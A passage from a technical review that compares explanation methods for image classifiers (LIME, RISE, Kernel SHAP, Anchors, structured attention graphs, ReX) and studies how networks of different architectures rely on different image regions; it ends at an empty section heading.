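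The RISE score is the first expectation in Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for LIME with a very wide kernel, so this version of LIME would rank regions in the same order as RISE if both used the same regions, coin tosses and baseline value. LIME gives an irrelevant region a weight of zero, but RISE gives it the average output, so only the differences within a RISE map are informative.

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two measures of a map's quality. Insertion starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels from highest score to lowest and averages the class probability along the way, so a higher value is better. Deletion removes the pixels in the same order, so a lower value is better. For the ResNet, RISE reached 0.73 on insertion, LIME 0.69 and occlusion 0.66. On deletion, they scored 0.11, 0.12 and 0.14. But RISE used 8,000 masks and LIME only 1,000, so part of RISE's lead may come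 from calling the classifier more often. Even with 8,000 masks, some of the RISE maps were visibly noisy.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the regions are the members and the output is the winnings. Devireddy (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods*, gives the formula for the value of region j among d regions:

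φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of regions that does not include j, and f(S) is the output when only S is visible. If we reveal the regions one by one in a random order, the Shapley value of region j is the average change in the output when j appears.

An exact calculation needs the output for every possible mask, which is out of reach for 60 superpixels. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced Kernel SHAP in 2017, showed that a regression gives the same values. It has the same masks, linear formula and squared errors as LIME, but no complexity penalty. What distinguishes it is the weighting of the masks and two constraints. A mask with k visible regions gets the weight

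π(m) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of masks with k visible regions. The constraints require the surrogate to match the classifier exactly when everything is visible and when everything is hidden. The coefficients therefore add up to the difference between those two outputs, which LIME's need not do.

LIME's kernel gives the most weight to nearly intact images, whereas Kernel SHAP weights nearly blank images as heavily as nearly intact ones. With 60 superpixels, the masks that hide a single superpixel have a combined weight of 1, and so do the masks that show a single one. The roughly 10¹⁷ masks that show exactly 30 have a combined weight of 0.07. In practice, an analyst samples the masks, so the coefficients are only estimates of the Shapley values.

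The change in weights affects the size of the scores. For the shape detector that needs all five superpixels (AND), each superpixel gets a Shapley value of 1/5 instead of LIME's 1/16, so the five values add up to the whole output. But each superpixel also gets 1/5 for a detector that needs any one of the five (OR). Shapley values therefore prevent the vanishing weights but don't distinguish between the two detectors.

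### Minimal sufficient sets

Methods that look for what is enough return a set of regions instead of scores. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define such a set through two conditions. Let x_S be the image in which only the regions in S are visible and all others have the baseline value. Then S is a minimal sufficient set if

1. the classifier gives x_S the same top class as the full image, and
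2. no smaller set contained in S also meets condition 1.

A sufficient set of 20 patches can be minimal even if an entirely different set of three is also sufficient, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest. The definition also depends on the baseline value. If the classifier already assigns the class in question to a fully masked image, the only minimal sufficient set is the empty one.

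A sufficient set isn't always necessary. In the OR example, the head is sufficient, but hiding it does not change the class. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses "complete" explanations. These sets preserve the class when shown alone and change it when hidden, and no smaller set inside them does both. They are generally larger than sets that are only sufficient. The complete explanation is the head and body together for both the AND and the OR classifier, so it doesn't distinguish the two.

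### Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues followed LIME with Anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule of the form "if these superpixels are visible, the class almost always stays the same, whatever happens to the rest". Its precision is the probability of this under random changes to the other superpixels:

precision(S) = P(class of z = class of x | z keeps the superpixels in S)

The search starts with an empty rule, adds one superpixel at a time and keeps the most promising candidates. It accepts a rule when its precision is very likely above a threshold such as 95%. From the accepted rules, it selects the one with the greatest coverage, the share of altered images to which the rule applies. The number of model calls varies by image because the method keeps sampling until it has enough data to distinguish the candidates.

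An anchor must hold for many versions of the rest of the image, whereas a minimal sufficient set as defined above must work against only one baseline. Chockler and colleagues consider the anchor's stricter requirement less suitable for images and say it produces much less intuitive results, but they give no measurements to support this.

### Structured attention graphs

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divide the image into a 7×7 grid and search for combinations of its 49 patches. They accept a combination N if the probability of the original class c is at least 90% of its value for the full image, and no smaller combination within N reaches that level:

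f_c(N) ≥ 0.9 · f_c(x), and f_c(n) < 0.9 · f_c(x) for every n contained in N

A beam search finds the combinations by extending several candidates in parallel. An attribution map supplies the starting patches. In each round, the search adds each of the 15 highest-scoring remaining patches to every candidate, runs the classifier on the results and keeps the best. This takes 45 classifier calls per round with three candidates and 225 with 15, so finding a set of ten patches takes roughly 400 or 2,000 calls. The search does not test every smaller combination, so a patch added early may have become redundant.

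*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) objects that the method is not truly black-box because it requires the model's gradients. The published version does require them, but only to guide the search. A RISE map could guide it instead, and the test for accepting a combination uses only the model's outputs.

The graph starts from up to three sets of patches that overlap as little as possible. The method removes one patch at a time from each set, records the new probability and stops following a branch once it falls below 40%. In one example, a VGG network mistook a seashore for a shopping cart because of a fence. The probability of "shopping cart" was over 83% with the fence and its reflection visible and 52% with only the fence, so the reflection added to the evidence, though it was not enough alone.

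Shitole and colleagues tested whether such graphs help people predict a classifier's output. Sixty students saw pairs of partly hidden images and predicted which one the classifier would score higher. Students given a graph averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten, while those given one of two kinds of heat map averaged 5.3 and 5.4. Guessing would average 5. Students given only the graph's starting sets, which resemble anchors, did significantly worse than those given the full graph. The participants were all engineering students and saw only ten images, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other users.

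### ReX

ReX (short for "causal responsibility explanations") has no fixed grid. Chockler and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible rectangles, with the rest set to the baseline value.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest sufficient combination that needs it.
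4. Split the rectangles of a sufficient combination again and repeat, until they have fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. Start again from another random split, 20 times by default, and average the results into a map.
6. Add pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility until the original top class returns.

*You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains that a part that is sufficient alone has a responsibility of 1, while a part that belongs to a smallest sufficient set of five parts has a responsibility of 1/5. If a class needs two rectangles together, ReX keeps one fully visible while it splits the other, then swaps their roles. The last step guarantees that the result is sufficient, but the result is only approximately minimal because ReX never checks whether it could drop a pixel it added earlier.

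The number of calls ReX makes to the classifier grows at most in proportion to 2ˢ · n · N, for s rectangles per split, n pixels and N starting splits. With the default settings and a 224-pixel image, this bound is about 16 million. Actual runs need far fewer calls because ReX refines only the smallest sufficient combination. If one rectangle were enough each time, each start would reach the size limit after about seven rounds of 15 combinations, so 20 starts would need about 2,000 calls. On the same hardware, ReX and LIME each took about 4 seconds to make a map, and RISE took about 10. ReX took about 6 seconds in total when it also extracted the set.

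ReX assumes that the most important pixels lie within the most important rectangles. This assumption can fail if the evidence is scattered over the image in small pieces, but Chockler and colleagues say they don't encounter this in practice.

Step 6 works with any attribution map, so it can be used to compare scoring methods by how much of the image is needed to restore the class. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, adding pixels in ReX's order restored the class after 3.3% of the image on average, compared with 6.5% for LIME, 10.3% for RISE and 67% for Kernel SHAP. This measure favours ReX because it ranks pixels by their part in small sufficient sets. All tools ran with default settings, so Kernel SHAP's result may reflect too few masks rather than a weakness of Shapley values.

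### Is 90% of the confidence enough?

Structured attention graphs and ReX differ in what they count as sufficient, and the developers of ReX have criticised the 90% rule. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) argue that a confidence threshold can be set so low that any combination of patches would pass. They add that even a fairly high threshold can admit uninformative patches when the classifier was unsure about the full image.

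The argument is right about low thresholds, but at 90% it applies only to images for which the original class had a probability of about 0.56 or less. Above that, 90% of the original probability is more than 0.5, so no other class can rank higher. If the original probability was 0.4, a combination that keeps 0.36 passes the test, although another class may now have 0.5.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening tested this with a 50-layer ResNet. At the 90% threshold, 94% of the sets on ImageNet still had the original class on top, as did 86% on ECSSD, a collection of photographs with complex scenes. When they lowered the threshold to 1%, the share on ImageNet fell to 2%. The 90% rule therefore accepts a minority of sets with a different top class, which an analyst can remove by also checking the top class.

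ReX's rule has the opposite weakness. If the classifier gives a class a probability of 0.95 on the full image, a set of pieces that gives that class only 0.05 still counts as an explanation, as long as every other class gets less. In one photograph of a tennis player, a piece of the player's shorts was enough for "racket", with a probability of 0.25. Two pieces that included part of the racket reached about 0.23. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening call this finding concerning. It may be a real flaw in the classifier, or the classifier may be responding unreliably to a scrap of cloth on a blank background.

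### Why exact sets are intractable

A 7×7 grid has 2⁴⁹ combinations of patches, or about 560 trillion, and an image has vastly more combinations of pixels. Even confirming that one candidate set is minimal is hard, because it requires ruling out every smaller sufficient set inside it, any one of which would show that the candidate is not minimal.

Revealing more of an image can make a classifier lose the class, so removing each region in turn is not enough to check that a set of regions is minimal. The set may lose the class when any one region is removed but regain it when two are removed. Chockler and colleagues found that the ResNet's average confidence as pixels were added in ReX's order was 11% higher than its confidence in the complete image, so some of the later pixels must have lowered its confidence.

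Chockler and colleagues prove that the check is co-NP-complete, so every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. (Earlier papers on ReX placed it in a somewhat harder class, DP.) The proof turns a logical formula into an artificial classifier for which the full set of inputs is minimal exactly when no assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. A fast check would therefore also give a fast way to decide whether a formula can be satisfied, which is a well-known hard problem. The result concerns arbitrary classifiers, so particular networks may still allow shortcuts, but a method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot rely on them.

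### Why one image has several sets

Objects have many recognisable parts, and a classifier may recognise an object from any of several combinations of them. Shitole and colleagues describe this as an OR of ANDs. Each minimal sufficient set is a group of patches that must all be present (the AND), and any one of these sets is enough (the OR). In theory, an image can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening give the example of an all-green image and a detector that requires half of the pixels to be green. Every choice of half the pixels is then a minimal sufficient set. An image divided into 49 patches can have at most about 6 × 10¹³ such sets.

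The number of sets found depends on the rules used to find them. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.9 sets per image for a VGG network if the sets cannot share patches, and 4.5 if any two can share one patch. (The first average does not fit their breakdown, in which 79% of images have only one set when overlap is not allowed.) Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, also used the 90% rule but blurred the hidden patches, and counted about 7 to 13 sets, depending on the classifier.

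Chockler, Kelly and Kroening searched ReX's maps for sets that don't overlap. For the ResNet, 92% of 3,923 ImageNet pictures had at least two such sets. The share fell to 48% when each set also had to keep 90% of the original confidence. So images often have more than one separate set, but part of the count comes from accepting sets with low confidence.

Having several sets in one image can also worsen the deletion score, even when the map is good. ReX found four separate sets in a photograph of a starfish, and the class probability fell slowly because removing one set left the others intact. The deletion score was 0.32, compared with 0.10 for an image of a bison with a single set.

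A single set of pixels per image is weak evidence for comparing classifiers. If ReX returns the head for one network and the body for another, either part may be enough for both networks. An analyst has to search for further sets or test each network on the set found for the other.

### What each method returns for AND and OR

The table shows each method's result for the cat with two superpixels, assuming that the head and body are indivisible, that "cat" is no longer the top class at an output of 0.1, and that Anchors requires a precision of 95%.

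| Method | Classifier A (AND) | Classifier B (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | High scores for both parts, because hiding either one loses the class | Zero for both parts, because the other one is still visible |
| Multi-scale pixel masking | High scores for both parts | Zero, except where a square covers both parts at once |
| RISE | Equal scores for both parts, above the average output | The same pattern, but with higher scores throughout |
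| Kernel SHAP | Equal scores, each half of the total effect | Exactly the same scores as for A |
| Anchors | One rule: head and body together | One rule: either the head or the body |
| Structured attention graphs | One starting set with both parts, and a sharp drop when either is removed | Two starting sets, one with the head and one with the body |
| ReX | Responsibility of one half for each part, and a set that contains both | Full responsibility for each part, and a set with only one of them, unless the analyst searches for more |

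## Do classifiers of different design rely on different parts of the same image?

Classifiers of different design tend to rely on the same object in a photograph, but often on different parts of it, even when they are almost equally accurate. Most of the evidence comes from comparing ready-made networks, which differ in size and training as well as architecture, so it shows much more clearly that explanations differ than why they differ.

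### How much of the image each classifier needs

Kelly and colleagues, who criticized the 90% rule, used ReX to find an approximately minimal sufficient set of pixels for each of 15 ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images. They tested three classifiers from each of the Inception, ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and EVA families. EVA models are vision transformers pretrained with a method meant for very large networks. Half of the images came from ImageNet's validation set, which has public labels, and half from its test set, which does not. They used the same settings and random seed throughout, so ReX started from the same rectangles for every classifier.

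| Family | Average set for each model, as a share of the image | Accuracy on the 500 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| EVA | 5.4%, 6.6%, 7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0%, 6.5%, 8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9%, 10.3%, 15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4%, 14.2%, 14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0%, 23.9%, 25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

The largest EVA model and one of the two largest ConvNeXt models needed about a twentieth of the image, while the Inception models needed about a quarter. Accuracy explains only part of this difference. The most accurate of the 15 models, a ViT, needed 9.9% of the image on average, nearly twice as much as the largest EVA model, which was 0.6 points less accurate.

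A Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the set sizes and checks whether some families tend to rank higher, found a significant difference between families (H = 1,176, four degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). A smaller check on 50 images from another collection, Caltech-256, also found a difference between families. On ImageNet, set sizes also differed significantly among the three models within each family, except the Inception family.

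The test used many images but only 15 networks. It shows that these networks differ, but not that a new ResNet would have larger sets than a new ViT. One of the ViTs tested has a larger average set than any of the three ResNets.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that the networks rely on details that don't generalise. But the EVA and ConvNeXt models were among the most accurate on held-out images, which counts against overfitting in the ordinary sense. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) provides earlier evidence that small sets can carry information that other networks can use. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, one network selected 5% of the pixels in each image. Networks of other designs then learned to classify the images from those pixels alone with 92%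 to 95% accuracy, about as high as new networks of the same design as the first. The pattern of selected pixels might itself reveal the class, though, so the experiment doesn't prove that the pixels show anything meaningful. Sets may also be small because some networks cope better with mostly blank images.

### Where the sets lie

To compare the sets' positions, Kelly and colleagues took the best-performing model from each family and computed the Dice overlap between their sets, using images that all five models classified correctly. The overlaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Sets of very different sizes can't overlap perfectly, so the table also gives two rough reference values calculated from the average set sizes. The first is the Dice value expected if both sets were placed at random in the image, and the second is the value if the smaller set lay entirely inside the larger.

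| Pair | Measured Dice | Random positions | Smaller set inside larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt and ViT | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| EVA and ConvNeXt | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| ResNet and Inception | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| EVA and ViT | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| ViT and ResNet | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| ViT and Inception | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| EVA and ResNet | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| ConvNeXt and Inception | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
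| ConvNeXt and ResNet | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| EVA and Inception | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

For every pair of classifiers, the pixel sets overlap more than randomly placed sets would, but far less than the maximum possible for that pair. The Dice value is lowest for EVA and Inception, partly because of the sizes of their sets. By the same rough calculation, about 37% of EVA's pixels lie inside Inception's set and about 32% inside ConvNeXt's, although the Dice value for EVA and ConvNeXt is twice as high.

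Any two competent classifiers will concentrate on the object, so their overlap should easily exceed that of random positions in the whole image. In the 1,000 ImageNet photographs sampled for *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), the object covers 18% of the image on average. Two sets of positions the same sizes as EVA's and ConvNeXt's, placed at random within an object that large, would have a Dice overlap of about 0.32, slightly more than the measured 0.29. This is only an approximation, because the objects in the two samples may differ in size. But it suggests that both networks rely on the object, while the parts of it they use overlap hardly more than they would by chance.

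ConvNeXt is a CNN, but its sets overlap most with those of the two transformers and much less with those of ResNet and Inception, so the overlaps don't follow the divide between CNNs and transformers.

The sets can differ greatly between classifiers, even on the same image. In a photograph of a seashell, most of the sets lay on the upper part of the shell, but the ResNet's was tiny, lay elsewhere, and had a Dice overlap of 0 with another network's set. For a picture of a pinwheel, only two of the five best models had sets with any pixels in common. Two classifiers can also depend on the same region of an image and still label it differently. For a picture labeled "home theater", EVA and a ConvNeXt model had very similar sets, but EVA classified it as "home theater" and ConvNeXt classified it as "television".

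Kelly and colleagues compared only the highest-ranked set for each network and did not test any network on another's set. The upper part of the seashell might therefore also be enough for the ResNet. Low overlap shows that the networks rank the evidence differently, but they may still be able to use the same evidence.

### Sets for wrong answers

One photograph in the sample shows a grey fox, which all five of the best models classified as a hyena. Their minimal sufficient sets for "hyena" lay on the middle and rear of the body, and none included the tail, whose black stripe and black tip would help a person recognise the species. The tail's absence does not show that the networks ignore it, because a set for "hyena" has no reason to contain evidence for "grey fox". A set for "grey fox", or a test of how the "hyena" score changes when the tail is hidden, would be more informative.

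Sets for wrong answers were larger on average. Because the models also differed in accuracy, Kelly and colleagues used a regression that accounted for differences between them. It found that sets for wrong answers were larger by 2.6 percentage points of the image (standard error 0.4). On Caltech-256, the difference was 3.3 points. The gap varied between models. One ConvNeXt needed 7.5% of the image when it was right and 12.2% when it was wrong, while the largest EVA model needed 5.2% and 6.5%.

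They propose checking a classification by comparing the new image's set size with the sizes for earlier right and wrong answers. They also concede that the effect is small and may have limited practical value. An average shift of 2.6 points can't identify individual errors unless a given model's set sizes vary little from image to image.

### What most classifiers have in common

In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) studied many more networks and emphasised agreement instead. They applied LIME to 81 ImageNet networks, all of which take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the superpixels were the same for every network. For each image, they combined the 81 maps into a consensus map and computed the cosine similarity between each network's map and the consensus. This similarity is 1 if the two lists of weights are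 proportional.

The average similarity to the consensus was 0.59 for AlexNet (an early CNN), 0.73 for GoogLeNet (the first Inception network) and 0.82 for a 16-layer VGG. It was 0.85 for both a 152-layer ResNet and a 161-layer DenseNet, a CNN that passes each layer's output to many later layers. More accurate networks were generally closer to the consensus, with a correlation of 0.81. The five networks ranked in the same order with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

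The similarity of 0.85 and the Dice overlaps below 0.31 measure different things. Averaging smooths out individual differences, so a map resembles the average more than it resembles other maps. If all pairs of maps had a similarity of s, each map would have a similarity of about √s with the average of many, so a score of 0.85 would correspond to about 0.72 between two networks. This conversion is only approximate because Li and colleagues squared the LIME weights before averaging. LIME also scores every superpixel in the image, while ReX returns a single small set.

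The consensus consists largely of the object. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 85 networks on bird photographs that come with outlines of the birds. The consensus matched the outlines better than any single network's map did. This fits the ReX results, in which the networks rely on the same object but on different parts of it. Li and colleagues caution that their images each contain one main object. In an example with several objects, the consensus did not always match the outlines.

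### A task without a single object

In some tasks, the evidence isn't concentrated in one object. Re Depaolini and Hasson studied networks that predict how authentic people find an AI-generated picture. They used 1,367 pictures that 25 people had rated separately for authenticity and quality. The networks output a score from 0 to 100 instead of a category, but the explanation methods work the same way.

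They started from six pretrained CNNs: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, a 50-layer ResNet trained without labels. They froze the networks' weights and trained only a regression head, a small add-on that turns a network's features into a rating. They trained ten heads for each network, with different random starting weights and different splits of the pictures into training and test sets.

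| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | The same, with quality held constant | Fidelity of LIME (R²) | Agreement of LIME maps across the ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

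People disagree about authenticity, so even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.82 with these ratings. The best networks reached more than three quarters of that. Their root mean square errors ranged from 7.1 points for Barlow Twins to 9.9 for ResNet152.

Pictures that look authentic also tend to look good, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.84. A network can therefore predict authenticity fairly well from sharpness, detail and other signs of quality. To find out which networks did this, Re Depaolini and Hasson computed the partial correlation between the authenticity ratings and each network's output (second column of numbers), which leaves out the part of both that the quality ratings can predict. It was close to zero for the two VGG networks. EfficientNetB3 was less accurate than either, but its output captured something about authenticity that quality does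 not explain.

LIME's fidelity does not reveal this. It was highest for the VGG networks, so a network that tracks the wrong property can still be easy to imitate. For the other four, the surrogate left about half of the variation in the output unexplained, and Re Depaolini and Hasson advise caution in interpreting the maps. Their LIME settings hid less of the image than the software's defaults. Each of the 1,200 masks kept a superpixel visible with a probability of 70% and replaced the hidden ones with the image's mean colour.

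### Agreement within and between networks

For a given network, the ten heads usually led to similar explanations. The LIME maps had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88, and the Grad-CAM maps 0.78 to 0.99. The agreement looks weaker when only the highest-scoring 5% of the image is compared, with an average IoU of 0.39 to 0.52 for LIME and 0.41 to 0.81 for Grad-CAM. DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3 had the least consistent Grad-CAM maps, although their predictions were about as stable as those of the other networks.

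All these figures concern the regression head. The ten versions share the same frozen network, so the figures don't show what would happen if someone retrained the whole network from a new starting point.

The maps agreed much less between networks. For each picture, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each network's ten maps and computed the rank correlations between these averages. With LIME, the correlations were generally low. Averaging ten maps should cancel most of the variation between heads, so that variation can't be the main reason. With Grad-CAM, the four networks other than VGG agreed moderately, but VGG's maps differed from theirs. This difference may reflect VGG's reliance on quality, or just the finer grid of its last feature maps.

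Maps from multi-scale pixel masking had correlations near zero for every pair of networks except VGG16 and VGG19, whose correlation was 0.35. These maps came from a single head per network. They are also very detailed, so two maps can highlight the same area and still correlate poorly pixel by pixel.

Agreement between maps varied widely around these averages from picture to picture, for both pixel masking and Grad-CAM. For some pictures, the pixel-masking maps had correlations above 0.5 across the networks. A single image is therefore weak evidence of how two architectures compare in general. Within two of the networks, Barlow Twins and EfficientNetB3, the heads agreed more on pictures that people had rated as more authentic, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.25. More consistent maps did not come with more accurate predictions, so this study does not support using agreement among heads as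 a sign that a prediction is right.

Re Depaolini and Hasson also averaged the predictions of all 60 versions. The average had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings and an error of 6.0 points, compared with 0.64 and 7.0 for Barlow Twins, the best single network in that experiment. Ten Barlow Twins heads have very similar outputs, and a standard formula suggests that averaging those alone would raise the correlation only to about 0.67. Most of the gain must therefore come from combining different networks, which is further evidence that the networks pick up partly different information.

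Pixel masking can explain the ensemble's combined prediction directly, but it is slow. LIME is faster and approximated the ensemble fairly well, with an R² of 0.6 to 0.7, but its maps correlated with those from pixel masking at only 0.5 to 0.6. Re Depaolini and Hasson concluded that LIME was not an adequate substitute in this case.

### Comparison with human perception

Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023) compared the parts of an image that different classifiers rely on with the parts that people use. Their paper, *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, is from an explainability workshop at the CVPR computer vision conference. They tested two CNNs and two transformers on 100 ImageNet photographs, each with a mask from an earlier user study marking the parts that people considered important. They made the classifiers' maps with Grad-CAM and with XRAI, another gradient-based method, which scores whole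 regions. The table shows the average IoU between the maps and the human masks.

| Network | Type | XRAI | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| EfficientNet B6 | CNN | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Swin | Transformer | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.08 | 0.10 |

With XRAI, both CNNs matched people better than both transformers did. With Grad-CAM, Swin came first and CaiT last. Only Swin's result reversed, although Morrison and colleagues describe the Grad-CAM result as the opposite of the XRAI result. The two transformers average 0.18 with Grad-CAM, slightly below the CNNs' 0.20. Morrison and colleagues call their work preliminary, and the safest conclusion is that the ranking of architectures depends on the explanation method.

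Nishankar and colleagues found a mechanism that can cause such reversals. They applied 13 explanation methods to eight networks and recorded how often the highest-scoring pixel fell within a box around the object. A random point would fall in the box 61% of the time. Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell in the box on 98% of images for a 50-layer ResNet, but on only 55% for one version of EfficientViT, a transformer with a simplified form of attention. Every position in that transformer's last feature map draws on the whole image, so the resulting map is much flatter and its peak no longer marks the object. LIME, which doesn't use the feature maps, stayed between 80% and 94% on all eight networks. A Grad-CAM map can therefore match a human mask poorly because of the method, even if the classifier relies on the object.

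*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares a CNN, a ViT and a newer type of network called Mamba with records of where people looked. It treats agreement between classifiers and people separately from agreement among classifiers, and points out that two classifiers can both differ from people and still agree with each other.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that, among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, those with higher accuracy were less similar to people in which parts of an image they relied on. It compared the networks with ClickMe, a collection of maps of the image parts that people find important. The most accurate network, which was right on 85.8% of ImageNet images, reached only 22% of the agreement that people have with each other, no more than BagNet33, which has 63% accuracy. Li and colleagues had found that more accurate networks were closer to the consensus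 and to the outlines of birds. Both findings can hold, since a map may cover the right object without emphasising the parts that people do. The newer comparison also extends to more accurate networks.

### What varies along with architecture

None of these comparisons isolates architecture. Kelly and colleagues note that their models, which came from the software library timm, differ in input size, number of weights and pretraining data. According to timm's *Model card for eva_giant_patch14_336.m30m_ft_in22k_in1k*, this version of the largest EVA model has about 1.01 billion weights and takes images 336 pixels wide. It was pretrained on a combination of six datasets, then fine-tuned on a larger version of ImageNet and then on the standard one. The library's *Model card for inception_v3.tf_in1k* lists 23.8 million weights, images 299 pixels wide and training on standard ImageNet alone.

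Whether a set counts as small also depends on the image resolution. EVA needs 5.4% of the image, which is about 6,100 pixels in the version that takes images 336 pixels wide, but about 16,900 in a version that takes images 560 pixels wide. Inception V3 needs 23.9%, or about 21,400 pixels. The gap between the two networks in pixels could therefore be large or modest, depending on the version of EVA.

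The ReX results suggest that training and scale matter. EVA is a vision transformer, but its sets are about half the size of the ordinary ViTs' sets, and ConvNeXt, a CNN, has sets as small as EVA's. The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two ViT Huge models has considerably larger sets than the smaller ViT Large. EVA's pretraining also included reconstructing hidden parts of images, which may have made it unusually robust to masking.

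Re Depaolini and Hasson avoided one of these problems by giving all six networks images of the same size. Their results still suggest that training matters as well as design. Barlow Twins, trained without labels, and ResNet152, trained with them, are both ResNets, but their pixel-masking maps had almost nothing in common. VGG16 and VGG19, which differ by three layers, were the only pair that agreed. The two ResNets also differ in depth by about a hundred layers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training.

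Nishankar and colleagues, whose networks ranged from 9 to 88 million weights, say that their benchmark does not separate the effects of architecture and capacity. *Explanation Alignment*, which compares model and human explanations across 195 ImageNet models, reports differences even between models with nearly identical performance, architecture and training. Attributing a difference in explanations to one design element therefore requires networks that differ only in that element.

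## Which design choices change the features a classifier uses?

The networks compared so far differed in size and training as well as architecture. Jiang and colleagues retrained two networks, changing one design element at a time. The normalisation layer mattered most, more than the choice between convolution and attention. But training had effects of a similar size, both in their experiments and in research on whether CNNs recognise objects by texture or by shape.

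### Counting sub-explanations

Jiang and colleagues start with minimal sufficient sets of patches, using the 90% rule of structured attention graphs, and blur the other patches. They delete patches from each set one at a time and run the classifier on each resulting subset. A subset counts as a sub-explanation if the classifier's confidence on it is at least half its confidence on the full image.

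A set of eight patches that preserves exactly 90% of the confidence has no sub-explanations if the classifier needs all eight, as in a logical AND. If each patch instead contributes an equal 11.25 points, any five patches preserve 56%, and the set has 92 sub-explanations (56 subsets of five patches, 28 of six and 8 of seven).

Jiang and colleagues describe compositional and disjunctive behaviour, and a network can show both. A classifier is compositional if its evidence adds up across patches, so that losing one lowers its confidence only a little. Having many sub-explanations is a sign of this. A classifier is disjunctive if any of several small sets of patches is enough for high confidence, so many small minimal sets suggest disjunctive behaviour.

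One study compared 13 networks on the first 5,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. All except VGG19 have between 19 and 28 million weights. Swin, Nest, DeiT and PiT are transformers that differ in how they arrange image patches and the attention between them.

| Network | Accuracy | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.5% | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
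| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50, three newer training recipes | 79.8–80.0% | 9.5–11.0 | 5.9–6.4 | 332–592 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| Nest-T | 81.5% | 7.2 | 8.8 | 6,006 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| PiT-S | 80.9% | 7.9 | 7.5 | 3,862 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 81.2% | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| PiT-S, distilled | 81.9% | 10.1 | 5.9 | 334 |
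| LeViT-256, distilled | 81.6% | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

ConvNeXt and the transformers trained without distillation have thousands of sub-explanations per image, while the other networks have hundreds. ConvNeXt doesn't use attention but still has more sub-explanations than DeiT-S or PiT-S, so attention can't be the cause. ConvNeXt also has many small minimal sets, so it is both compositional and disjunctive.

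The averages don't describe a typical image well. Eight patches have only 254 subsets, not counting the empty one and the full set, so nine sets of eight patches could supply at most about 2,300 sub-explanations. If each subset counts once, Swin-T's average of 7,268 must come largely from images with much larger sets. One set of 14 patches that contribute equally and together preserve 90% of the confidence would add 6,475. Jiang and colleagues point out that all the networks behave much alike on many images, and the differences appear only over a large dataset.

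The counts also depend on the blur. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a flat grey for four of the networks, ResNet50's count fell from 297 to 234 and LeViT's from 254 to 235, but ConvNeXt's fell from 5,360 to 769 and Swin-T's from 7,268 to 1,374. Swin-T still had more sub-explanations than ResNet50, but six times as many rather than 24 times, so the size of the difference depends partly on the baseline value. The order of the set sizes reversed, with Swin-T needing 7.0 patches per set under grey and ResNet50 needing 7.7.

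### Receptive field and normalisation

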